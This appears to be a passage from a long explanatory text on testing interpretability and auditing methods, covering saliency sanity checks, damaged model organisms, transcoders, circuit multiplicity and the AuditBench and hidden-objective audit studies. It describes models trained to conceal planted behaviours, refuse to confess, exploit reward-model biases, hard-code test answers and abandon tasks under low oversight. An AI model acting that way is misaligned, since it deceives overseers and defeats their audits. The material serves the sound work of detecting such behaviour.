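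When Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights, the gradient maps changed but the Guided Backpropagation maps hardly did, even when every layer was random. The Guided Backpropagation maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks outlines in an image without using a classifier. Only two of the methods fully passed, according to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023). For some others, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. With integrated gradients, a bird remained visible after they had randomised several blocks of the network, but the signs of the values had become random, so a correlation that took account of sign fell to zero.

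Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of images could have produced the failure. One data set was MNIST, where each image shows a single handwritten digit on an empty background. A correct map for a trained classifier would highlight the digit. A random network may also respond mainly to the digit, because the image contains nothing else. The two maps would then look alike even if the method worked perfectly. Ordinary photographs with one object in the centre may have the same problem.

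In causal terms, the task is a confounder, since it determines both which images the tester uses and what the trained classifier learns. Yona and Greenfeld therefore measure the effect of training on the map for an image *x* across several tasks:

Λ(x) = Σ over *t* of [S(x; M(t)) − S(x; M′)] × Pr(t | x)

Here S is the saliency map, M(t) is a classifier trained on task *t*, M′ is a random network, and Pr(t | x) is the probability of the task given the image. The original test included only ordinary tasks. If a method ignores the classifier, the difference should be zero for every task, so one clear exception shows that the method doesn't always ignore it.

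They built three kinds of task in which the correct map should differ from a random network's:

- They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a classifier to detect the deletion.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one classifier to name the addition and another to name the digit.
- They placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a classifier to name only the item from the first group, here the espresso.

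Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on these tasks. In the second and third kinds of task, the maps highlighted the object that determined the label. Yona and Greenfeld could mark the maps as correct because a classifier could reach high accuracy only by using that object. This justification is strong for the digits and shapes, where accuracy was 99%, but weaker for the photographs, where it was about 77%.

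These results show that Guided Backpropagation can respond to what a classifier has learned, but the original failure still stands. On the same photographs and networks, the gradient maps had changed while the Guided Backpropagation maps had not. Adebayo and colleagues also cite a theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues, who found that, under certain conditions, Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image even from a network with random weights. An auditor has good reason not to use it to debug a classifier of ordinary photographs, but no proof that it fails on every task. This fits Adebayo and colleagues' proposed rule of rejecting a method for a task if the method doesn't respond to something the task depends on.

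The gradient's success is also weak evidence in its favour. A method that returned new random noise each time would pass both original tests, because its maps would always change. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that even a carefully run check may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods. Passing it is far from sufficient, and is necessary only on tasks where correct maps would have to differ.

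### Damaged model organisms

Model organisms can fail as tests because training damaged them. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal note from Arcadia Alignment (June 2026), compared organisms from three public collections with the models they came from. Most of the organisms kept their general knowledge, but they followed instructions less well and had less consistent preferences.

Some of the worst examples came from AuditBench, a collection of models with hidden behaviours for testing auditing methods. One of these models formatted its reasoning correctly only 56% of the time, compared with 100% for the original model. Several others kept mentioning the invented documents used to train them. Of 18,584 replies, 15.2% mentioned a fictional AI system or laboratory from those documents. The group examined 300 of these replies and judged the reference unrelated to the prompt in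 41% of them.

An AuditBench developer replied that the team had deliberately trained its models without reasoning, in a new chat format, which probably explained the broken reasoning. The main AuditBench results also came from a different set of models. Another commenter considered most of the evidence weak, since anyone who trains a model to be poetic or flattering should expect it to follow instructions less exactly. These are fair criticisms of the word "fried", but leaked training data is still a problem for a testbed. The leak would usually make the hidden behaviour easier to find, so failing on a model that leaks counts more heavily against a method. Broken reasoning could make the behaviour harder to find for a method that relies on the model's explanations.

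Wang and colleagues investigated whether damage and failure occur together. They first measured how often each organism showed the planted behaviour with and without the trigger, since an organism that always shows it hasn't learned the condition. They then compared the organism with its original model in four other respects. Three of the 11 earlier projects they surveyed had reported none of these four comparisons.

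Wang and colleagues applied the checks to 80 organisms from *Pando*, which Zhong and colleagues had made from Gemma-2-2B. Each organism reads a description of a car and answers yes or no to whether to buy it, following a hidden decision tree of one to four levels. Zhong and colleagues had trained the organisms to imitate the correct answers. Wang and colleagues trained a new version of each from the same original model and with the same rule, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They required every new version to follow its rule in at least 95% of held-out cases.

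These are the average scores, where 100% means indistinguishable from the original model:

| Check | How the researchers measured it | Released organisms | Retrained organisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test | 97% | 98% |
| Conversation | Grades from a language model on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions | 86% | 94% |
| Natural reasoning | Whether a language model could tell the organism's working on maths problems from the original's | 47% | 88% |
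| Natural activations | Share of words decoded from the change in activations that did not reveal the planted behaviour | 99% | 99% |

The reasoning score is 2 × (1 − the judge's accuracy), capped at 100%. A judge who guesses is right half the time, which gives a score of 100%, while a judge who is right 77% of the time gives 46%. The released organisms thus followed their rules well but reasoned in a recognisably different way. One of them gave no reason when asked to explain a decision, because it had been trained only on one-word answers.

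### Did the damage cause the failures?

Wang and colleagues tried nine tools on both versions of each organism. For each tool, a language model saw ten of the organism's decisions along with the tool's output and wrote a rule. A second language model applied this rule to 90 other cars, and its accuracy was the tool's score. Two of the nine were baselines that used only the ten decisions.

The logit lens tended to improve most on the organisms whose general knowledge and conversation had recovered most. Together, the changes in the four health scores explained 25% of the variation in the logit lens's improvement, beyond what tree depth explained (p = 0.0002). A circuit tracer was the only other tool with a significant link after correction for multiple tests, but leaving out a single organism could raise its p-value to 0.23. Even for the logit lens, no single health score correlated significantly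 with improvement.

In one example of the improvement, the organism's rule depended mostly on the car's brand and usually rejected BMWs. Across six cars that followed this pattern, "BMW" appeared among the logit lens's top ten words 13 times before retraining and 64 times after. Before retraining, four out of five attempts to recover the rule mentioned only price. Afterwards, four out of five mentioned both brand and price, and average accuracy rose from 56% to 76%.

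These results are correlations, and the researchers' own analysis of the released organisms shows that such correlations can mislead. Organisms with better general knowledge and conversational ability also had their rules recovered better by every tool that used a language model. Those tools included the baseline that saw only ten correct yes-or-no answers, which an organism's conversational ability could not have affected. The correlations arose because some rules were simpler than others. A three-level tree may reduce to "buy if the car is used", which is easy to guess and does less damage to the model during training. Once Wang and colleagues controlled for how well a single feature of the car could predict the answers, the correlations were no longer significant.

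The before-and-after comparison avoids this problem because each organism keeps the same rule, but it can't rule out the effects of everything else that retraining changed. The researchers adjusted the training settings for each organism, and 13 of the 20 deepest trees needed non-default settings. Those settings could have affected both the organism's health and the legibility of its activations.

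Some support comes from 19 organisms that Szablewski and colleagues built. The logit lens's score on these correlated with general knowledge (0.76), conversation (0.61) and natural reasoning (0.58). The activation oracle showed no significant correlation. Most of the logit lens correlation came from the difference between organisms trained with DPO and those trained by imitation, so damage may only indicate which training method was used.

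The direction of the link isn't consistent either. Wang and colleagues also trained 163 medical organisms with a bias related to the patient's race, gender or age, and read them with the Jacobian lens, a relative of the logit lens. Among the race-bias organisms, the lens revealed more about the bias in those that conversed better (a correlation of 0.29). Among the gender-bias and age-bias organisms, it revealed less in those that did (−0.40 and −0.49). So an auditor who finds that an organism is damaged can't assume that a method would have done better on a healthy one.

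Most white-box methods did poorly in *Pando*. Damage could plausibly explain the logit lens's poor results, but there is no robust evidence that it explains the failures of the other methods. An auditor should still count those failures against them, at least for finding rules of this kind.

### Finding the fault

A failed test is worth repeating before looking for a fault, because some failures are bad luck. When Wang and colleagues ran one gradient-based tool five times on the same *Pando* organism, its accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%, but it was perfect every time on an organism with a one-question rule.

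If the failure persists, the auditor can run a positive control, a case in the same testbed that the method should certainly handle. To check the deception probe, for example, the auditor could train the same kind of probe on the same organism's activations to tell English replies from French ones. If this probe also fails, the activations or the code are probably at fault, and the deception result means little. If it succeeds, the basic set-up works, though the deception labels may still be wrong.

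An auditor can use a second method with different assumptions, white-box or black-box, to check whether the organism has the property it was trained to have. Suppose the probe doesn't respond when an organism denies believing that its user is female. The auditor can give the organism a translation task that depends on the user's gender, like those Cooney and colleagues used. If the organism acts on the supposed belief, the label is probably right and the probe missed a lie. If it doesn't, the training may have failed to create the belief, and the probe may have been right not to respond. When both methods fail, the auditor learns less, since the answer key could be wrong or both methods could be bad.

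The most informative step is to change the suspected feature and keep everything else as similar as possible. Yona and Greenfeld changed the task, and Fakhar and Hilgetag replaced the chip. For a damaged organism, Wang and colleagues offer a convenient way to reduce the damage gradually, by mixing its weights with those of the original model:

mixed weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × organism's weights

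In one age-bias organism, the planted behaviour was about as frequent at *q* = 0.8 as at *q* = 1, and it fell below the required rate only at 0.6 or less. As *q* fell over the tested range, medical accuracy rose from 82% to 97% of the original model's. An auditor could run the failed method at several values of *q* that keep the behaviour strong. If damage caused the failure, the method's score should rise as the organism recovers. A flat score is weaker evidence against that explanation, because mixing the weights may also weaken the internal trace the method has to find.

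As with the pass mark, the auditor should write down the suspected fault and the expected result before changing the testbed, to avoid altering it repeatedly until the method passes. If the positive control works, the second method finds the answer and the repair makes no difference, the failure should count in full against the method for the claim tested. If the testbed is faulty, its result no longer counts against the method, but the method is still untested and the auditor still needs a reason to rely on it.

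## What a pass shows, and whether passing is sufficient

If the method does reach the pass mark, the auditor still needs several premises to get from that result to trust on the target model:

1. The method passed the testbed.
2. The target model has the same kind of structure as the testbed, at least in the respects that affect the method.
3. The method's assumptions hold for the target model and for the data on which the auditor runs the method.
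4. Nobody tuned the method to the testbed.
5. The score measures the property that the audit's claim is about.
6. So the method will do about as well on the target model.

The test result establishes only the first line. An auditor can look for tuning or a badly chosen score without examining the target model. Checking that the structure is the same and the assumptions hold is harder, because both depend partly on the target model, whose ground truth is unknown. Passing would be strictly sufficient only if these premises held for every method that passed, so one clear counterexample refutes strict sufficiency.

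### A false feature from one repeated point

A very small counterexample involves a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that reads a layer's input *x* and predicts the layer's output. In one common form,

predicted output = W(out) × TopK(W(in) x + b(in)) + b(out)

W(in) determines what each transcoder feature responds to. TopK keeps the few strongest responses and sets the rest to zero. W(out) determines what each active feature adds to the output, and the two b terms are constants.

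An SAE describes what the activations contain, while a transcoder is supposed to describe how the layer computes. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) points out that a transcoder could predict the layer's output accurately using a different computation from the layer's, just as two sorting algorithms can return the same list.

Olah's example is a network that returns the absolute value of each number it receives:

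y(i) = ReLU(x(i)) + ReLU(−x(i))

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For an input of −0.4, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.4. Olah trained transcoders on inputs whose entries were either zero or random numbers between −1 and 1. The transcoders passed this test, recovering the two terms for each entry almost exactly.

Olah then made 5% of the training data a single repeated point *p*, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The network was the same as before, but the transcoder now learned an extra feature:

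p × ReLU(λ(p·x) − b)

Here p·x is the sum of the first three inputs, and training determines λ and b. With λ = 1 and b = 2, for example, the sum on the repeated point is 3, so the feature has strength 1 and correctly outputs 1, 1, 1, 0 and so on. On most other inputs the sum is below 2, so the feature is inactive. One feature represents what would otherwise take three, and training favours this because it penalises having many features active.

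The transcoder predicts the output correctly but gives the wrong explanation for it. In the real network, the first output depends only on the first input. In the transcoder, the first output at the repeated point rises equally with each of the first three inputs, as if the network had memorised that point. An auditor looking for a secret trigger phrase would take a strong interest in such a feature. Repetition produced this error, and web text is full of repeated passages, such as licence notices.

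Olah also found a partial remedy. The Jacobian of a layer is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, and the false feature makes the transcoder's Jacobian differ from the network's. When Olah added a penalty for that difference, the false feature disappeared, although some of the correct features came out slightly distorted. Olah does not consider the problem solved, because a transcoder can partly avoid the penalty by using features that have large weights but barely activate, and because superposition probably blurs the Jacobians of real models in ways that a transcoder shouldn't reproduce.

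Olah calls the note very preliminary and adds that a transcoder can deviate only so much, because it replaces one layer at a time. These caveats concern how common such errors are in real models. A pass is still not sufficient, because the same method on the same network went from right to wrong when only the data changed.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) provides related evidence from real models. It reports how well the Jacobians of six transcoders matched those of the Gemma 3 models they were trained on. In late layers, the transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than a baseline built from the models' own neurons, on a scale where 1 is perfect alignment. Nearly all of the transcoders' agreement with the models came from features that closely resembled single neurons. This measure therefore provides little evidence that the other features are faithful, though it doesn't prove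 that any of them are false.

### When the testbed suits the method

Transcoders also do fairly well on a more realistic testbed. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward layer to fire at once, so each layer's output is a sum of eight known vectors. Transcoders matched the true vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.709, compared with 0.465 for SAEs.

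This is good evidence that transcoders beat SAEs on this network, but the result may not carry over to ordinary models. The researchers gave both methods the true number of neurons and the true number active, which nobody knows for an ordinary model, though the ranking also held with 4 or 16 active features. They also built the network to have the sparse structure that both methods are meant to find. The transcoder's recovery was imperfect even though it predicted the layer's output almost perfectly, with a normalised error of 0.01, and the same was true of SAEs on artificial data.

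Even a mathematical proof that a method works depends on premises of this kind. Joshi and colleagues' sparse shift autoencoder learns from pairs of texts that differ in some of their concepts, and under stated assumptions it provably recovers those concepts. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, it can't separate them. It would get a perfect score on a testbed whose designer varied them independently, but that score wouldn't show how it performs on data in which they change together.

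### Explanations that fail on new inputs

Auditors often want an explanation so they can predict what a model will do in untested situations. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether explanations that fit familiar inputs also fit unfamiliar ones. They trained two-layer transformers to close brackets in the right order, using 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. The models were almost perfect on new arrangements and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

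Researchers often study an attention head by keeping only the main directions in which its activations vary. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's head this way and put it back into the model. With as few as four dimensions left, the simplified model agreed with the original almost 100% of the time on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original still answered correctly but the simplified model often didn't, so anyone relying on the simplified activations would have underestimated the original model. These activations seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, and lost finer detail that the model needed for unfamiliar patterns.

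A second simplification led to the opposite error. Friedman and colleagues forced the head to attend only to the position it scored highest. This version closely matched the original on three tests but did slightly better on the fourth, which used deeper nesting. An auditor relying on it would have overestimated the model, and the other three tests would not have revealed the error.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models that predict the next character of Java code. Simplified heads agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, though there was no clear gap on more deeply nested Java. The largest gaps came from words that had already appeared in the same piece of code. For one simplified head, agreement on these words fell to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages.

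All these models were small, and the researchers simplified one component at a time. They suggest that fitting the simplification to more varied data might narrow some of the gaps. Still, unfamiliar inputs matter most in an audit for hidden behaviour, since testers would probably have noticed misbehaviour on familiar ones.

### Many explanations for one network

A score can also fail to measure the right property because many incompatible explanations receive the maximum. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute it, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

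The network had two hidden layers of three units each, so the researchers could check every possible circuit. They found 85 that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. They could interpret each circuit as a series of logic gates in an average of 535.8 ways, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for units that responded to interventions as the algorithms' steps would. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

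The problem was worse in larger networks. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

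Without a compiler's answer key, a tester who checked only whether a circuit reproduces the output would pass any of the 85.

How much this matters in language models is less clear. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was always to continue a repeated sequence, and only the frequency of the tokens varied. The circuits had different connections, but those found with rare tokens generally worked on common ones and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, a core of shared connections recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests distinguished the two mechanisms. This evidence suggests that different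 circuits can be alternative descriptions of a single mechanism.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in a circuit analysis and traced their effects through to a statement for a regulator. The resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so an analyst's choices could change the substance of what the regulator was told.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied named groups of neurons, a kind of finding an auditor might report. Three small language models answered two-step questions, such as a riddle that leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to the answer, Scar. For each question, Yavuz picked 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). This usually shifted the model's preference from Scar to Simba,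 while replacing 12 random neurons never did.

Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each 12-neuron group. Across the three models, the full group had flipped the answer in 28 cases. In 17 of those, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip it alone. The neurons do affect the answer, but calling them "the" mechanism would be too strong.

In another of Yavuz's experiments, a group of 12 neurons passed several checks but had little to do with the content of the questions. Zeroing them in a model answering questions about capital cities reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%. Zeroing random neurons had almost no effect, and the result held on new questions. But when Yavuz gave the 12 neurons their values from a question about a different capital, almost nothing changed. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model relied on, and showed no sign of carrying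 information about any particular city.

Méloux and colleagues accept that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. An auditor who wants to rule something out needs more, because two circuits that agree on every tested input may disagree on others, and disabling one may leave the other working.

### The extrapolator's circle

An auditor might reasonably ask for evidence that the target model resembles the testbed. This request faces a difficulty that the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries*. Trott reviews the argument in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. Scientists study a stand-in, such as a rat, when they can't learn enough by studying the target directly. To show that the stand-in is suitable, they have to show that the relevant causes work the same way in the target. But if they already knew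 that, they would hardly need the stand-in.

LaFollette and Shanks (1995), in *Two Models of Models in Biomedical Research*, used this argument against a common view of animal experiments. They accept that animals are a good source of hypotheses about people, but they object to using animals to test those hypotheses, because such tests require that the species have no causally relevant differences. They argue that researchers can establish this only through tests on people, which animal experiments were mainly meant to avoid.

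Their examples show that a shared function is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Rats, pigs and people can all get rid of phenol, a toxic chemical. People process 80% of it by combining it with sulphate and 12% by a second route. Rats divide it about equally between the two, while pigs use the second route for 95%. Even rats and mice, which are closely related, gave the same result for only 70% of the substances tested for causing cancer. Trained lies and strategic deception could likewise work by different mechanisms.

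Steel's way out of the circle is comparative process tracing, in which researchers compare only the stages of the causal chain where a difference is likely and would matter. Aflatoxins, poisons made by moulds, cause cancer in rats but have not been found to do so in mice. Researchers could not ethically feed them to people to find out which animal was the better guide, but they could compare how the three species break the poisons down. Mice detoxify them very effectively at a late stage, and rats and people do not, so the rat is the better model.

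*Extrapolation of causal effects* (2019) argues that comparative process tracing is unlikely to help in typical economic and policy applications, and that several rival strategies need so much knowledge of the target that the original experiment becomes unnecessary.

Unlike a toxicologist, an auditor with access to the weights can run almost any experiment on the target model, as often as necessary, and can compare many stages without knowing the model's true features. To check a transcoder, the auditor can compare its Jacobian with the real layer's and search its training text for repeated passages. To check a simplified model, the auditor can try unfamiliar inputs, as Friedman and colleagues did.

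The deception probe is a harder case because testers have no independent way to establish what either the organism or the target believes, so the argument for trusting the probe is still circular.

### Findings that carried over

People who defend small models as a guide to large ones can point to induction heads, the kind of attention head that predicted "urs" after the second "Mr D". Trott's *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* summarises the evidence that these heads occur in models of many sizes. They also develop at similar points in training, work with the same kind of partner head and tend to sit at similar relative depths.

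Trott offers a reason for this success. Language models learn by predicting the next token, and detecting a repeated sequence is an obvious way to improve those predictions. Repetition is also defined in terms of tokens, the units a model works with, rather than an abstract human category. Deception has neither advantage, so induction heads are a weak precedent for a deception probe.

Trott also ran a test with an even simpler component, heads that attend to the token immediately before the current one. The test covered nine training runs at each of four sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Trott found that these heads emerged at about the same time everywhere, after roughly 2 billion tokens of training, but that the layer in which they appeared varied considerably. A researcher who had studied one of these models could have predicted that the others would have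 such a head, but not where to look for it. (Trott measured only where the heads attend, and did not test what they contribute to the model's predictions.)

These cases show that a finding can transfer, but an auditor needs a method's accuracy to transfer, including to mechanisms that small models don't have. Even correctly identifying a mechanism may not be enough. In the Java models, the head that fared worst under simplification appeared to be an induction head, so a researcher could have identified the mechanism correctly and still misjudged how well it would work in another programming language.

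Defenders of animal research similarly argue that it works in practice. The philosopher Ronald Giere observed that all of the roughly thirty substances known to cause cancer in people also cause it in laboratory rats, at high doses, so rats have perfect sensitivity on this list. LaFollette and Shanks reply that specificity matters too. In one study, 19 of 20 substances that were probably harmless to people gave rats cancer, a specificity of 5%. If both figures were right, a positive result in rats would multiply the odds that a substance is dangerous to people by only 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05. LaFollette and Shanks add that the known human carcinogens may not be representative of the unknown ones.

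We can accept that reply and still use animal experiments and testbeds. LaFollette and Shanks themselves hold that an animal experiment can show which hypotheses are worth testing in people. Similarly, passing a testbed is a reason to try a method on the target model, where the auditor can treat its findings as hypotheses to check.

### An audit with a hidden objective

The case for testbeds is stronger when the test resembles a real audit. Marks and colleagues ran such a test in 2025, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarises. A "red team" trained a language model to exploit known biases in a reward model (the system that scores a model's answers during training) and not to reveal this objective.

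Several "blue teams", who did not know the objective, then investigated the model with techniques that included behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. Several of them identified both the hidden objective and the biases the model was exploiting. Their success depended heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to it failed.

This is better evidence than a score on a toy network, because the teams worked blind on a language model trained to conceal something and could have given the wrong answer. The game shows that people can uncover a planted objective under fairly realistic conditions. Anyone who thinks testbeds give no assurance at all has to explain that result.

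The teams that passed used several techniques together, so their result can't be credited to any one interpretability method. They also had the target model's training data, so their success may not carry over to an auditor who has only the model's weights. The team that failed lacked that data, but it is hard to say how much this contributed to the failure, since a single team might have failed for other reasons.

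People had also planted the objective, and a model that acquired one in ordinary training might not have such informative training data. Testing one model with one hidden objective can't show how often the same teams would find a different objective, or how often they would report one in a model that had none.

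## Repeating the test on testbeds built in other ways

A method that passes on one model organism may have found the planted behaviour, or only something that the training left behind. A second organism made by the same recipe will probably contain the same residue, so the auditor needs one made in another way. Suppose an auditor is 60% confident in a method after one pass, and tries it on an organism from a recipe that leaves no such residue. If 8 in 10 reliable methods but only 2 in 10 unreliable ones pass on this organism, a pass multiplies the odds by 4 and raises the auditor's confidence to about 86%. (These figures are invented.)

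### Traces of the training topic

Minder and colleagues measured this residue in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They examined 33 organisms, built from seven language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had learned to give bad advice, six played a guessing game about a secret word, and one had acquired a fondness for cats. For each organism, the researchers:

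1. ran the organism and its original model on 10,000 passages of text unrelated to the training topic;
2. subtracted the original's activations from the organism's at the middle layer, for each of the first five tokens;
3. averaged the differences over all the passages, which gave one vector for each position;
4. translated these vectors into words, and separately used them to steer the organism while it answered ordinary requests.

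At the most revealing position, between 20% and 80% of the top words were relevant to the organism's special topic. These averages should contain little information about that topic if training had changed only how the organism handles it. When the researchers asked a cake-baking organism for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered reply began "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method".

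They then gave these results to an agent built on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to the two models. It identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of the organisms, compared with 39% for an agent that had no activation results but could send 50 prompts. The first agent's relative advantage was larger on details, where it scored at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of the organisms, compared with 1% for the second agent.

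Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. When every training example is about cakes, a model can reduce its training error by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the organism's activations that lay along the trace with the corresponding part of the original model's. All three models they tried became worse at predicting the training documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. The third, Gemma 3 1B, was sensitive to replacements in almost any direction, so its result on ordinary text is hard to interpret.

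Broad chat training left little or no trace of this kind. A method that passes the test by reading the trace may therefore find nothing in a model that picked up a bad behaviour from varied training data. The method might still work there for some other reason, but passing the test is no evidence that it would.

One remedy is to mix unrelated text into the training data. Adding one unrelated document for every ten on the topic weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts no agent averaged more than 2 marks. But mixing also weakened the false beliefs, especially in Llama 3.2 1B, so some of the improvement may be due to the weaker beliefs.

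A matched control addresses the problem more directly. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes five organisms made from Qwen3-8B, each paired with a control trained on the same user prompts but always with good answers. One organism abandons a list of tasks 25–60% of the way through when its instructions suggest low oversight. If a method flags this organism and its control in the same way, it has probably detected the training topic rather than the laziness.

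### The four groups in AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted each of 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B in four different ways, producing 56 models. Some behaviours are obvious, such as flattering every user, while others appear only in certain contexts, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. All the models play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

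The researchers planted the behaviour in half of the models with transcripts of 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it and 3,000 ordinary ones. For the other half, they used 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. Many of the resulting models admitted the behaviour when asked, which a model competently hiding something would not do, so the researchers also trained every model not to confess. In the supervised version, the model imitated replies with the confessions removed. The other version used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which treats those edited replies as good examples and the original confessions as bad ones, and the KTO models confessed less than the supervised ones.

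The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it had one extra tool. Once it had written 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and it succeeded if a language model judged that any of them described the planted behaviour. It investigated each target 16 times with each set-up.

Across all the set-ups, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group (documents and supervised training) and 22.2% on the hardest (transcripts and KTO). The five white-box tools were activation oracles, SAEs, the logit lens and two kinds of steering. Their average effect depended on the group:

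| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | White-box tools compared with no extra tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Supervised | 6.7 points better (46.9% against 40.2%) |
| Transcripts | Supervised | Less than 1 point apart (both about 34%) |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points worse |
| Transcripts | KTO | 3.8 points worse |

A tester would have concluded that white-box tools help if they had used only the first group, and that they do harm if they had used only the last. The average over all four groups is close to zero, which doesn't describe the result in either of those two groups.

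The effect can also depend on the behaviour. Wang and colleagues gave an auditing agent three white-box tools for investigating their medical organisms. All three improved its scores on organisms with a racial bias, but steering lowered its score on those with an age bias by 0.21 on a five-point scale.

A testbed's training recipe can also favor black-box methods. The most successful tool in AuditBench was batched text completion, in which a second language model wrote a batch of varied text openings and the target continued them as plain text, outside the chat format. The agent succeeded in 58.0% of runs with this tool, compared with 35.5% with no extra tool. But its success rates on the two document groups were 86.6% and 82.6%, which implies an average of about 31% on the two transcript groups. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that this pattern fits the training format, since models trained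 on plain documents tend to reproduce them when they continue plain text.

Something similar helped with a model that gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. When a tool made the target write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. But this relied on training data full of such users. A model that acquired its bias naturally might never have seen such data.

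The groups also differed in that the researchers tuned the tools only on supervised models. They chose settings such as steering strengths and filter thresholds using 12 models from the two supervised groups, and the published results include the behaviours in those 12. This tuning may explain part of the white-box tools' better results on supervised models.

The original KTO data also contained a mistake. On average, 11.2% of the training pairs presented a user's message as the reply to imitate, and the models learned to invent replies from the user. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran all their experiments, so the figures above don't reflect the error. They list other limits that remain:

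- they planted every behaviour by narrow training, which may make the models easier to audit than a model whose behaviour emerged more diffusely;
- the main results use a single base model;
- the base model has faults of its own, so an agent can find a real problem and still get no credit.

### Evidence that the agent did not use

The AuditBench success rate measures a tool and an agent together. To assess the tools separately, Sheshadri and colleagues showed each tool's output to a language model that knew the planted behaviour and asked whether the output would point an auditor towards it. Some tools did well on this test without helping the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and offer three explanations for it.

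Agents may leave a tool unused. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the ordinary version of text completion, the agent never tried it. Another tool let agents choose the opening words of the target's reply, but they often chose words the target would probably have written anyway.

A tool can also distract the agent. One tool supplied summaries of 50 conversations from Petri, a program that automatically tests models for worrying behaviour. The summaries raised the number of runs in which the agent found excessive deference to users from 17 to 41 out of 64, but lowered the number in which it found a hidden concern for animal welfare from 60 to 37. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them. Steering towards honesty was worse, because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have. The agent followed these false leads, and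 its overall success fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

Finally, an agent can see relevant evidence and fail to form the right hypothesis. One target cheats on impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The SAE showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code. The same tool worked well on a target biased against AI regulation. It showed features about AI governance and regulation, which led the agent to ask about specific laws, and the agent found the bias in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1 without the tool.

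These losses can hide a good signal completely. Suppose an unaided agent finds the behaviour in 36 of 100 models, and a tool provides good evidence for 30 of the models it would have missed. If the agent follows up a third of this evidence, it gains 10 models. If false leads make it miss 10 that it would otherwise have found, the total is still 36. (The figures are invented, apart from an unaided rate close to AuditBench's.)

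An auditor should therefore measure both the signal and the success rate. A tool with a strong signal but a poor success rate may only need better filtering or a better investigator, while a tool with no signal needs replacing. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap between the two may narrow as agents improve, so a success rate measured with one investigator shouldn't be applied to another without a new test.

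### Matching how often the behaviour appears

The AuditBench groups may differ simply because models in some groups show their planted behaviour more often, which gives any method more to find. All 56 models showed the planted behaviour more strongly than the original model, but the researchers didn't make the groups equally strong. Szablewski and colleagues controlled for the strength of the behaviour.

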